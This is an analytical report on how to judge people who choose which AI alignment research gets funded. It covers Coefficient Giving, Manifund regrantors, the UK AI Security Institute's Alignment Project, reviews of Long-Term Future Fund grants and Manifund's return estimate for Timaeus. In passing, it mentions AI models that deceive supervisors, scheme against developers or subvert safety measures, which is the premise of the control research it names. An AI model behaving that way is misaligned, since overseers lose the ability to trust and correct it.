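# How to judge the track record of people who pick which alignment research gets done

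## Who picks alignment research, and what good picking would mean

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Some prove theorems about how machines learn, while others run experiments on existing models, for instance to find out whether a monitor can catch a model that tries to deceive its supervisors. Grants fund much of the work outside AI companies. Work inside the companies depends on managers who assign staff and computing time.

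In this report, a selector is a person who decides which alignment research gets done. There are few selectors, and the amount of money they direct has grown quickly, so it matters a good deal whether they choose well. This is difficult to judge, mostly because it may take ten years or more to learn what a research direction was worth.

### The selectors

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly named Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. These figures cover more than alignment research, since fieldbuilding includes things like training programmes. *Three things that surprised me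 about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025) puts the technical safety team's own grants at $40 million in 2024 and over $140 million in 2025, handled by three grant investigators.

A former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving roughly estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide work full time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. If Coefficient Giving's $1 billion were divided among them, ignoring every other funder, each would account for $17 million to $33 million a year. To move faster, Coefficient Giving now requires active sign-off on a typical grant from only one person besides its primary investigator. It approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Having so few people approve a grant also makes its success or failure easier to attribute to a particular person than it would be under a large committee.

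Some donors and platforms give budgets to outside individuals, called regrantors, who decide which grants to make. The funding platform Manifund has run regranting for AI safety every year since 2023, and its *Regranting in 2026* (2026) puts the 2025 programme at 13 regrantors and $2 million. Manifund argues that many part-time grantmakers' first $100,000 will do more good than a professional's last $100,000, because any one grantmaker's view is limited and many people have the knowledge or contacts to notice a few good opportunities.

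Governments tend to use panels. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with money from companies, foundations and other governments. The first round drew more than 800 applications, of which the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. UK AISI's programme page, *The Alignment Project*, now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, so the first round may be the whole record for some time.

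The choices made by research leads inside AI companies are the least documented. Outsiders see mainly what the companies publish. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) studied Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI through a literature review, which cannot show the projects a research lead turned down or stopped early. Arb Research's 2025 survey of technical AI safety, which drew only on public information, entered "None" for OpenAI's public alignment agenda. The survey also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". If that is accurate, it is unclear who chooses the research there. Yet a lot of labour depends on these choices. Arb Research guessed that more than 500 full-time staff across the industry work on a single approach, which adjusts a model's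 behaviour after its main training.

Not everyone agrees that the job takes unusual skill. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, posting as lukeprog (2026), told potential applicants that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. In the comments, the writer Scott Alexander pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose part-time selectors, sometimes including Alexander, look into applicants for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars on common-sense grounds. Alexander argued that if this works and is easy, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same. If it is hard, the fund does harm and should stop. Muehlhauser, who like Alexander offered no measurement, replied that good organisations can have funding gaps for more ordinary reasons, such as wanting a wider mix of donors. Muehlhauser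 also knew of specific information that counted against some of the fund's grantees, and wondered whether selectors with more time would have made the same choices.

### Selection judgment

To measure the skill, one has to say what it is. Selection judgment is the ability to choose research that turns out more valuable than what a stated alternative rule would have chosen from the same options. Suppose a selector funds a set of projects S, and the rule, with the same applications and the same budget, would have funded a set R. The selector's gain in that round is

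V(S) − V(R),

where V is the total value that the projects eventually produce. In any one round this difference contains a good deal of luck. Judgment is whatever keeps it positive on average over many rounds. The rule can be anything that someone could really have followed, such as a lottery or a preference for well-cited applicants. It has to be stated, because a selector may beat one rule and lose to another.

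Good picking differs from a high success rate. The table uses six invented proposals that all cost the same, with enough money for three of them. Ines and Tom are two selectors, and the last column is a rule that funds the most-cited applicants.

| Proposal | Met its aims? | Value | Ines | Tom | Citation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 3 | funds | | |
| B | yes | 2 | funds | | |
| C | yes | 4 | funds | funds | funds |
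| D | yes | 3 | | | funds |
| E | no | 0 | | funds | |
| F | yes | 30 | | funds | funds |
| Successes | | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total value | | | 9 | 34 | 37 |

Ines has a perfect record, but a lottery would have done better. The six projects are worth 42 in total, so three drawn at random would be worth 21 on average, while her three are worth 9. Her perfect record is also unsurprising, because five of the six proposals would have met their aims whoever funded them, and half of all possible draws of three contain no failure.

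Tom backed a failure and still beat the lottery by 13, but he lost to the citation rule by 3. Even his win over the lottery is weak evidence of judgment. Of the 20 ways to draw three proposals from six, 7 give a total of 34 or more, so a random draw would do at least as well as Tom about a third of the time.

### Obstacles to measuring it

No funder has such a table for real work, partly because the value column fills in slowly. Alignment researchers mostly worry about AI systems that do not exist yet. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* calls it a central challenge to identify useful work that people can do now, because the worlds in which the research matters "will have been radically transformed by AI development". If transformative AI arrives within a few years, as Coefficient Giving thinks possible, funders will be able to judge today's grants sooner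 but will have less time to use what they learn.

In the meantime, an evaluator has to judge a project's real value by a proxy outcome, meaning something observable such as citations, adoption or later funding. The Alignment Project's own check is narrower. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, staff review each final report to see whether the project achieved its agreed outcomes, which corresponds to the "met its aims" column of the table. Most of the money is also very recent. Coefficient Giving's figures imply a total of roughly $1.5 billion for 2024 to 2026, with about two thirds of it in 2026.

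Muehlhauser counts experience as one of the organisation's strengths because its staff have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and have seen the results, partly through private information about grantees. They may well have learned a lot this way, but outsiders cannot check because they cannot see the private information.

Waiting would not settle everything, because informed people disagree about what counts as progress. Arb Research lists the assumptions behind each line of work, some of which conflict. The case for adjusting models' behaviour step by step assumes, among other things, that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice. Research on AI control starts from the worry that early powerful systems are already working to subvert the safety measures around them. Someone who expects deception to be hard will put a low value on much control research, while someone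 who expects it to be easy may think step-by-step adjustment only makes models look safe.

People who disagree in this way also disagree about who picks research well. A commenter under Mendel's post argued that most of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers lack a technical understanding of the hard parts of alignment, and so pass over work that people with that understanding think might help. A colleague of Mendel's wrote in the same thread that Mendel's knowledge had improved the team's grants in theory and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Both comments rest on a view about which research is valuable, and neither would persuade a reader who holds a different one. People can even disagree about whether a project did good or harm. Under Muehlhauser's post, another commenter called Coefficient Giving's past grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

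A written strategy would at least state in advance what a funder hopes to get. The 2026 essay *What’s wrong with grantmaking?* argues, based on conversations with grantmakers, that the major funders do not seem to have an explicit strategy that they judge proposals against.

The record also lacks results for projects that nobody funded. Ines would never learn that F was worth 30, because without her money F might not have happened. In the Alignment Project's first round, more than 700 applicants received nothing, and only funded projects file reports. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones". A patient evaluator could trace the rejected projects that went ahead on other people's money, but those are the ones that some other selector liked. Without data on the low-rated projects, nobody can check whether low ratings went with poor results. This problem,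 known as range restriction, also affects research on scientific grant panels.

When a project succeeds, several funders may have a claim to the credit. A selector deserves credit for counterfactual impact, the difference a grant made compared with what would have happened without it. If another funder was ready to pay for F, Tom's grant did little more than free that funder's money for something else. Real cases are usually mixed. Manifund lists $335,000 for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of scheming against their developers, among its regrantors' best decisions, but acknowledges that $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund came earlier. The Alignment Project names 16 backers, and each funder may score applications by its own criteria.

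People close to a project could often say more about who mattered, but may prefer not to. *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*, an essay about the neighbouring field of AI policy, warns that organisations can damage their most important relationships by publicly claiming credit.

### Hits-based giving

F alone supplies 30 of the 42 units of value in the table. Outcomes are heavy-tailed when a few projects account for most of the total value. Many funders of alignment research believe their outcomes are heavy-tailed, and some have built a policy on that belief.

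The policy is hits-based giving, which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 deaths. The other has a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented (0.1 × 5,000 = 500), and the organisation regards them as equally promising. When the organisation, then called Open Philanthropy, first set out the approach in 2016, it was open to supporting work more than 90 percent likely to fail, as long as the expected value was high enough.

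The main support for this comes from history. The Rockefeller Foundation funded agricultural research that set off the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving around a billion lives, and one such success would make up for a great many failures. Open Philanthropy acknowledged some possibility of survivorship bias in such examples, since the failed bets of the same period are mostly forgotten, but replied that it had not drawn them from a huge pool of philanthropists. That reply is reasonable, but it supports the strategy of taking large risks and offers little evidence about whether any given person can tell a good risk from a bad one.

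Hits-based giving makes it hard to judge a selector from a small number of grants. Suppose one selector's grants each have a 10 percent chance of becoming a hit, and another's have a 5 percent chance. After 20 grants each, the weaker selector will have at least as many hits 39 percent of the time. After 200 grants each, the figure drops below 4 percent. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) counts 189 grants in 2025 on the public list of Coefficient Giving's fund for transformative AI, so a large organisation can reach such numbers in about a year, but an individual would need much longer. The calculation also understates the difficulty, because it assumes that all hits are equally large and that everyone recognises a hit on sight.

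Hits-based giving also removes some of the usual warning signs. Open Philanthropy expected outsiders to see it as overconfident and underinformed, because the best opportunities would lack strong evidence and expert consensus, and it conceded a real risk that the outsiders would be right. An excellent hits-based funder and a poor one may therefore look much the same for years. Coefficient Giving tries to guard against this by having its investigators forecast the odds of success and tracking those forecasts. It also declines to fund a project if it is unsure what success would look like. It relies on track records to choose grantees, on the grounds that past performance predicts future results. It would be useful to know whether this is also true of grantmakers.

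### Proposals that selectors help to create

Much of a grantmaker's job is getting good proposals to come in, as well as choosing among those that arrive. "But grantmakers don't just evaluate proposals; we elicit them", writes Mendel, who spends most working hours on this, by drafting calls for research, pitching ideas to researchers and steering applicants towards more ambitious plans. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* explains that for most of the activities Coefficient Giving would like to see, neither it nor other funders receive promising applications, so its staff also identify a gap, look for a founder and help the new organisation get started.

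An accept-or-reject record would miss much of this, as Mendel's own example shows. The researcher Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of computing time for an experiment. Mendel talked with Gross several times and encouraged more ambitious plans, which led to a $1 million grant to Gross and Rajashree Agrawal. They later founded Theorem, a start-up that works on mathematical proofs that software does what it should, and say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high otherwise. The record would show only one request and one approval. A lottery or a citation rule, applied to the applications as they came in, could at most have funded the $10,000 experiment.

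The Alignment Project partly separates shaping proposals from choosing among them. Shortlisted applicants spend four weeks reworking their proposals with a research sponsor, and then a panel independent of the sponsors assesses the results. An evaluator could in principle compare the proposals before and after those four weeks, and study the panel's choices separately. At Coefficient Giving, the person who shapes a proposal is often the person who recommends it, so the two contributions are much harder to distinguish.

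Mendel and Muehlhauser both argue that when Coefficient Giving fails to hire a grantmaker, it will probably have one grantmaker fewer, and the money will sit in an account for another year. If they are right, a new grantmaker with ordinary judgment could still do a lot of good, because the alternative would have been no grant at all.

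## The 2021 review of Long-Term Future Fund grants

The most direct check on a selector is a retrospective review, which looks up what became of the grants a few years later. An early public attempt was a review of the Long-Term Future Fund, which pooled donors' money and made mostly small grants to early-stage projects, increasingly on AI risk. The fund was part of EA Funds, a grantmaking platform within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time.

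Nuño Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, reviewed the grants from two rounds, November 2018 and April 2019. A small new group of managers made these grants, which were more speculative than those of the previous manager, who had mostly backed established organisations. The April round was much larger, with 21 grantees and a total of $875,150, according to EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019). The managers chose its grants through a mix of independent votes and discussion, so the record is hard to divide among individual managers.

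Sempere worked alone and quickly, searching for each grantee on Google and on two forums where people in the field post their work. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere contacted few people, partly to save time and partly to see how much could be learned from public information. Five grants worth $195,000 were excluded because of a perceived conflict of interest, leaving 23 grants.

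| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere summed this up as "a 30 to 40% success rate", which is lower than the table implies. Eleven of the 23 grants (48 percent) did at least as well as expected, even counting all six grants with very little information as failures. Those 11 received 41 percent of the money. Sempere may have added the five omitted grants to the total and counted them as failures too, which would give 39 percent by number and 33 percent by money. This is a guess, since Sempere did not explain the figure, and counting unassessed grants as failures would be hard to defend.

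The success rate depends heavily on what one assumes about the six unknown grants.

| Assumption about the six unknown grants | Success rate by number | Success rate by money |
|---|---|---|
| All failed | 11 of 23 (48%) | 41% |
| Left out of the count | 11 of 17 (65%) | 63% |
| All succeeded | 17 of 23 (74%) | 76% |

They were also larger than the rest, at about $48,000 each against $30,000. Sempere at first took the lack of public information as a sign of failure, but followed up on some of the grants and found that a few had led to work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to understand. The true rate is therefore probably above 48 percent, but it is unclear by how much.

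A review of later rounds would face the same difficulty. In their payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, which covers 327 grants, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues note that 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to report on their grants publicly. Some may have had good reasons for privacy, but an outside reviewer would have no way to tell which of these grants succeeded and which failed.

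### Too little success or too little risk

Sempere found the result intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. When Sempere posted the review on a forum, one commenter's first reaction was that the results were too positive for the fund to be taking enough risk. Another commenter set aside the six unknown grants and thought the fund looked well calibrated, since six grants had exceeded expectations, five had met them and six had fallen short.

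Sempere argued in the comments that it can make sense to think better of a fund for failing more often if the available grants are a mixture of "golden tickets", "sure things" and "duds", and the sure things are worth much less than the average of the other two.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose all grants cost the same. A safe grant always yields a value of 1. A long shot has a 5 percent chance of yielding 100 and otherwise yields nothing, so it is worth 5 on average. A dud never yields anything. Three funds make 20 grants each.

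| Fund | Safe grants | Long shots | Duds | Expected success rate | Expected total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 16 | 4 | 0 | 81% | 36 |
| Bold | 4 | 16 | 0 | 24% | 84 |
| Careless | 4 | 0 | 16 | 20% | 4 |

The bold fund succeeds less than a third as often as the cautious one but produces more than twice as much on average, because a successful long shot is worth so much. If a successful long shot were worth only 10, the cautious fund would come out ahead, 18 to 12. The two funds would break even if it were worth 20, since a long shot would then be worth as much on average as a safe grant.

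But the careless fund also has a low success rate. The bold fund has a 44 percent chance (0.95 to the power of 16) of getting no hits, which would leave it with the same record as the careless fund, 4 small successes and 16 failures. The careless fund produces that record every time. Anyone who sees it, and who started out thinking the two funds equally likely, should therefore favour "careless" by about 2.3 to 1. A single hit would rule out the careless fund, so a reviewer needs to record how large the successes were.

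Sempere doubted that real grants resemble lottery tickets, and gave the example of GovAI, which studies AI governance. One would expect it to produce a spread of small, medium and occasionally very large successes. A run of failures is then simply a bad sign, and some visible successes make a very large one more likely. This assumption seems more natural for research, because a project that falls short of a breakthrough often leaves behind a usable result or a better-trained researcher.

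A commenter replied that a high success rate could still be a bad sign. If a fund prefers proposals that look typical or safe, it may exclude the best ones. It could then have many successes and still do worse than a lottery among all applicants, if the outliers it missed carry enough of the value. The commenter thought it implausible that this fund was worse than a lottery. The review could not test whether it was, because it covered only projects the fund had chosen.

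The review also could not test for large successes. Another participant pointed out that the published figures were consistent with 99 percent of the impact coming from one grant, possibly even one that Sempere had rated "not as successful as hoped for". Sempere agreed that the review needed more categories and called the lack of any estimate of total value one of its weaker points. Both sides were therefore drawing conclusions about risk from data with almost no information on the size of the payoffs.

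### What "than expected" leaves open

A reader asked whether Sempere meant the fund's expectations, Sempere's own, or what one would generally expect of donations in this area. Sempere replied that the grants were too different to put on a common scale, and that the test had been whether each one achieved the purpose in the fund's published rationale, or something similarly valuable if plans had changed. This is close to asking whether a project met its aims, so a modest project that did what it promised gets the same mark as an important one.

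The word "expected" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the average outcome or the most likely one. Coefficient Giving's example is a grant with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. Nine in ten grants like that will fall short of the average outcome, even if the selector has judged the odds perfectly. An even split above and below expectations therefore suggests that the fund was making fairly safe bets if "expected" means the average outcome, but the split is little evidence about risk if it means the most likely one.

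This also weakens the interpretation that the fund was well calibrated. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen, and the fund's managers seem not to have stated any probabilities. In a public question-and-answer session after the September 2020 round, Adam Gleave, then one of the managers, said they scored each proposal from −5 to +5, where 0 meant no impact. Gleave thought it might make sense to start forecasting outcomes for some of the larger grants.

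The scores could still help test a way of choosing grants. Gleave wanted to know whether the fund should favour proposals that most managers liked or fund anything that at least one manager was excited about, and suggested looking back at grants on which the managers' scores had differed widely. This test would still omit proposals that the fund had turned down. Gleave was not aware of any rejected proposal that had turned out really well, but had not checked systematically, and acknowledged that the managers would hear only about those that someone else had funded.

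Sempere did notice that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to fare significantly better. A commenter who had read the full private review agreed, and thought regular readers of the forums could have guessed most of the verdicts from what they already knew of the grantees. If so, simply funding people with relevant experience might have scored about as well as the managers did. Testing this would require knowing how many experienced applicants the managers rejected and what those people went on to do.

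### The cost of publishing a bad verdict

Sempere wrote an assessment of every grant reviewed but published only two of the assessments. In *Measure is unceasing*, Sempere (2021) lists five options, from publishing every evaluation to publishing only the totals, and describes the chosen one, two examples plus the totals, as the least risky. A researcher who has produced nothing may already feel bad about it, and a public verdict could lead others to treat them poorly. Most of the grantees had probably taken a reasonable gamble. The verdicts were also speculative, and a mistaken one could do the grantee a lot of harm.

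These are good reasons, but without the full evaluations, readers cannot check 21 of the 23 verdicts or correct any errors in them. Some of the fund's managers did see the private version, and a few told Sempere that it was at least somewhat useful.

The two published examples give some idea of how much judgment went into the rest. One was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he had made since then averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at about 7 cents a view, or roughly 30 cents after allowing for Miles's other income, and rated the grant more successful than expected. Views are a proxy outcome. Sempere acknowledged that the grant's value probably depends on whether the videos lead people to become researchers or donors, or change society more broadly, and that this was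 still uncertain.

The other grant was $50,000 for Kocherga, a community hub in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Its organiser told Sempere that the grant had kept it running until 2020, after which it supported itself and moved its events online. Sempere found the case for its impact "pretty similar to the one three years ago" and rated it as successful as expected. That rating seems to mean mainly that Sempere had learned little that would change anyone's mind. Neither grant paid for alignment research itself, so a success rate for these rounds only partly measures skill at choosing research.

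### The $100,000 video game

Three years later, in *Review of Past Grants*, a forum user, Nicolae (2024), looked into a $100,000 grant that the fund had made to a company called Lone Pine Games in July 2022. The grant was for a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI that will let people switch it off. Almost two years after the grant, Nicolae could find no trace of the game online. The company's only release was a city-building game from 2020, which it had since abandoned.

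The fund manager who was the grant's primary evaluator replied that the grant was bad in retrospect, though the developer might still publish something. The manager would probably not make it again, partly because of the missing results and partly because money had become scarcer. The manager said that in mid-2022 funding was so plentiful that good opportunities were extremely hard to find. This is a fair point, since selection judgment should be assessed against the options available at the time, but outsiders would need to see the other applications to know how far it excuses this grant. The manager also argued that most early-stage ventures of this kind produce nothing.

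A commenter on *Review of Past Grants* distinguished the complaint that the game never appeared from the complaint that it would have been a poor use of money even if it had. Hits-based giving is a good answer to the complaint that a finished game reached few people, but a weaker one when there is no game, because it should be easier to predict whether a developer will deliver than whether the public will care. Another manager believed that the developer had put in the promised hours. The fund had not tied payments to progress, and this manager said that working out suitable criteria could easily double the time it takes to evaluate an application.

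People disagreed just as much about a game that had succeeded. *Universal Paperclips*, in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips, drew more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One of the fund's managers knew of nobody who had started technical AI safety work because of it and saw roughly no traceable long-term impact. Someone else in the thread knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through the game, and guessed that it would have been worth more than $100,000. Nobody cited a survey of people in the field, which might reduce the disagreement.

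One failed grant is very weak evidence about the fund, because a hits-based fund that makes hundreds of grants will have some embarrassing ones whether its managers are good or bad. Nicolae chose this grant because the recipient was a company and not an individual. Nicolae claimed to have found numerous others, "many even worse", but did not list them. One of the managers asked for the list to compare it with the fund's internal progress reports, which grantees filed every six months. Several commenters wanted an evaluation of a fair sample instead. One estimated that a fund giving away $1 million a year could use 2 percent of that, or $60,000 over three years, to pay a competent outsider for four to six months of work.

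### Reviews by the fund itself

The fund's managers had a plan that would take less work, which was to look closely at a past grant when the grantee applied for another one. One manager explained in an early forum discussion that they expected many grantees to reapply, and thought managers would review past work more carefully when real money was at stake. Gleave confirmed that the managers evaluated past work in detail at renewal. They also looked back informally at grants that had been controversial or had gone especially well or badly.

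This is probably a sensible way to decide whether to fund someone again, but a poor way to measure the managers' own success, because the people who reapply are not typical. Someone whose project failed may not ask for more money, and someone who used a grant to move into a good job doesn't need to. Gleave expected that most grants would not be renewed, since many grants to individuals paid for a career change or a one-off project. Gleave also thought that the fund should be more systematic, but that evaluating every small grant in detail would not be cost-effective.

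The growing workload soon made this harder. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, an essay by a former chair, the managers made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023. In the 2024 discussion of the video game, one manager said that the fund had commissioned some retrospective evaluation but had been unhappy with the results, and that such evaluation should be a priority for the next half-year.

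Since then, the fund does not appear to have published a systematic review of what its grants achieved. Its managers announced in August 2026 that it would close. By then it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, so Sempere's sample of 23 covers less than 3 percent of them.

### Outside evaluations of the fund

Donors could also turn to Giving What We Can, which evaluates other evaluators and grantmakers to decide where to recommend giving. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, it recommended the Long-Term Future Fund as a top-rated fund. It found that the fund attracted high-quality applicants, had a good basic process for choosing among them and could put more money to use. It also wanted the fund's managers to record more and better reasoning for their grants and to answer applicants faster.

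These findings concern how the managers chose grants, and are only weak evidence of how the grants turned out. A good process is some reason to expect good results, but two funds with equally sound procedures could differ greatly in how often they recognise an important idea. Giving What We Can also compared the fund with one run by Longview Philanthropy and found no justifiable reason to prefer either for an additional donation. The two may have been equally good, or the method may have been too weak to detect a difference. The researchers spent about 10 working days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence, and acknowledged conflicts of interest, limited access to information and a lack of direct expertise in the area.

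A favourable evaluation of a fund goes out of date when the people who chose its grants leave. Several managers had joined and left during the former chair's time at the fund. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the departing head explains that the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a new name because the old track record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement", and a different team had not earned it. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* likewise does not extend its 2023 conclusion to the new fund.

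The new fund's managers have promised quarterly reports with impact assessments, the first due before the end of 2026. Giving What We Can expects to evaluate the managers in early 2027, once they have made some grants. It had hoped to complete several evaluations of funders working on catastrophic risks in 2026, but according to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, only one of the eight candidates it approached, a nuclear weapons policy fund, was available and ready.

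## Counting later successes: Manifund and the first grant to Timaeus

Sempere's review of the Long-Term Future Fund did not estimate how large each success was. One way to get a figure is to count follow-on funding, the money a project raises from other funders after an early grant. Manifund (2026) does this for its regrantors' $143,000 grant to the alignment research group Timaeus, and argues that this one grant more than pays back everything the regranting programme has spent.

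### Manifund's public record

Donors to the programme give their money to Manifund, a registered charity, which sets a budget for each regrantor. A regrantor finds a project, writes up the reasons for funding it and recommends an amount. Manifund can get the money to the recipient within a week. For every grant, Manifund publishes the regrantor, the recipient, the project description, the amount and the regrantor's reasons, partly so that regrantors build track records. If a grant is unsuitable for publication, Manifund asks the regrantor to take it to another funder. An outside reviewer therefore has much more information about Manifund's grants than about those of the Long-Term Future Fund, which kept some grants private.

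In July 2026, Manifund's *Where regrantors give* listed 331 grants by 22 regrantors, totalling $5.1 million across 201 projects. That is about 15 grants per person, too few to tell whether someone is good or mediocre at picking rare successes. In the 2025 programme, Ryan Kidd, Austin Chen and Neel Nanda made 90 of the 146 grants, while Ethan Perez and Alexandra Bates made two each. Perez gave $100,000 of his roughly $110,000 to Forethought, which studies how to navigate the transition to superintelligent AI. Four other regrantors also funded Forethought, so if it does very well, five people will have the same success on their records.

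Manifund gives larger budgets to regrantors whose choices it likes, sometimes very early. Its *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, from the summer of 2023, announced that Evan Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch would each get an extra $50,000 for their "excellent regrants". The projects had hardly begun, so Manifund must have been judging how promising the choices looked. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has instead tried making budgets depend on a later panel.

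### From a six-month project to a $160 million grant

In 2023 Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues asked for money on Manifund to spend six months on developmental interpretability. They wanted to study how structure forms inside a neural network during training, especially at phase transitions, when that structure changes abruptly. They aimed only to find out whether this was a viable approach to alignment. They had no other funding yet but had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and to another funder, Lightspeed.

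Rachel Weinberg, one of the regrantors, offered to add 10 percent to what others gave. Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had mentored Hoogland at the training programme ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), took up the offer, and together they gave about $113,000. Abramovitch added $10,000 to bring the project's funding past $125,000. Kidd, who co-directs MATS, later gave $20,000, after Hoogland's team said it needed more money within a week to hire another research assistant.

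The team launched Timaeus that October. The Survival and Flourishing Fund soon gave it $455,000, according to Manifund, and both funders gave more in 2024. Coefficient Giving gave Timaeus grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to found a larger nonprofit. Clark (2026) reported its launch as Sequent in *Import AI 461*, and the founders renamed it Resolution two weeks later. Coefficient Giving then awarded it $160 million, its largest AI safety grant to date. Resolution reports that the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

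### The 53-fold return

Manifund asks what the early donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a start-up and they had bought "impact equity", a share in the good it would go on to do. It credits Timaeus with 20 percent of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023:

(0.20 × $160,000,000) ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53.

The regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million at 53 times its original size, more than the $5.2 million Manifund says it has regranted to date.

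The 20 percent share is a guess. Manifund considers it conservative because about half of the founding team came from Timaeus, but acknowledges that Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the UK institute, may deserve a lot of the credit. Four of the seven founders named in Resolution's launch announcement did come from Timaeus. Nobody outside Coefficient Giving can tell how much it would have given to either group alone.

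The choice of grant total also matters, because only $108 million of the $160 million is certain. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The table shows what the regrantors' stake would be worth under different assumptions.

| Share credited to Timaeus | Full grant of $160 million | Base of $108 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.82 million (27 times) | $2.58 million (18 times) |
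| 20% | $7.63 million (53 times) | $5.15 million (36 times) |
| 50% | $19.08 million (133 times) | $12.88 million (90 times) |

At Manifund's own figure of 20 percent, and counting only the base, the stake is worth slightly less than the $5.2 million total. If the full sum arrives, Timaeus must deserve at least 14 percent of it for the claim to hold.

Manifund says it also assumes that all donations in a year were one funding round and that Timaeus sold the same percentage of its impact equity each year. If that was 10 percent, the 2023 donations would value Timaeus at about $6 million and the 2026 grant would value it at $320 million, 53 times as much. Any other percentage gives the same ratio, as long as it is the same in both years. But nobody sold any equity, so there is no actual percentage to look up. If Timaeus had sold 10 percent in 2023 and 20 percent in 2026, the return would be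 half as large. Start-ups often sell a smaller share in later rounds, and if Timaeus had done the same, the return would be higher.

The formula also leaves out dilution. Start-ups usually raise money by issuing new shares, which shrinks the fraction that earlier investors own. If Timaeus had issued new shares worth 20 percent of the organisation in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 donors would have kept 51 percent (0.8 cubed) of their original stake, and their remaining stake would be worth $3.9 million. It would be worth more than $5.2 million only if the new shares issued each year were worth less than about 12 percent of the organisation.

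A more basic problem is that funding for the whole field grew over the same period. Coefficient Giving expected its commitments to AI safety and related work to be about six times as large in 2026 as in 2024, so an organisation whose grants grew at the same rate would show a sixfold "return" in two years. Dividing Manifund's multiple by six leaves about 9, which makes the stake worth $1.3 million. This correction is crude because it relies on one funder and starts a year late, but some such correction seems necessary.

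The result also depends heavily on when it is calculated, even though the quality of the regrantors' 2023 decision stays the same. A year earlier, with Coefficient Giving's two 2025 grants in place of the $32 million, the same formula would have given a multiple of about 6 and a stake worth $0.8 million.

### Is later money evidence of good judgment?

An evaluator could reasonably use follow-on funding as a proxy outcome. Later funders know more than early ones, because they can read the papers and see how the team works, and they also have their own money at stake. Their decisions come within two or three years, while the value of the research may take a decade to emerge. The evaluator could collect funding records for all 201 projects without being an expert in any of them, and a project's failure to raise more money is informative too. The largest later funder of Timaeus had not backed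 it in 2023, so it had no early choice to defend.

However, the multiple measures money going into research, so it would be the same if the research came to nothing. Resolution's founders say they are making research bets "all of which could fail", and that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale. They wanted so much money partly because they plan to automate research, which takes a lot of computing, and because they expected one large organisation to raise money more easily than several small ones. An equally good group that worked with pencil and paper would have needed less money, so the multiple for its early donors would have been much smaller.

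The original proposal contained better tests. Hoogland's team expected to know within six months whether the approach had promise, and to produce concrete new alignment techniques within two years. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a 2025 review for Manifund, Jesse Richardson concluded that the approach had proved worth pursuing and that its main idea about phase transitions seemed to have held up. Richardson pointed to numerous papers but acknowledged not being well placed to judge how likely the agenda was to succeed.

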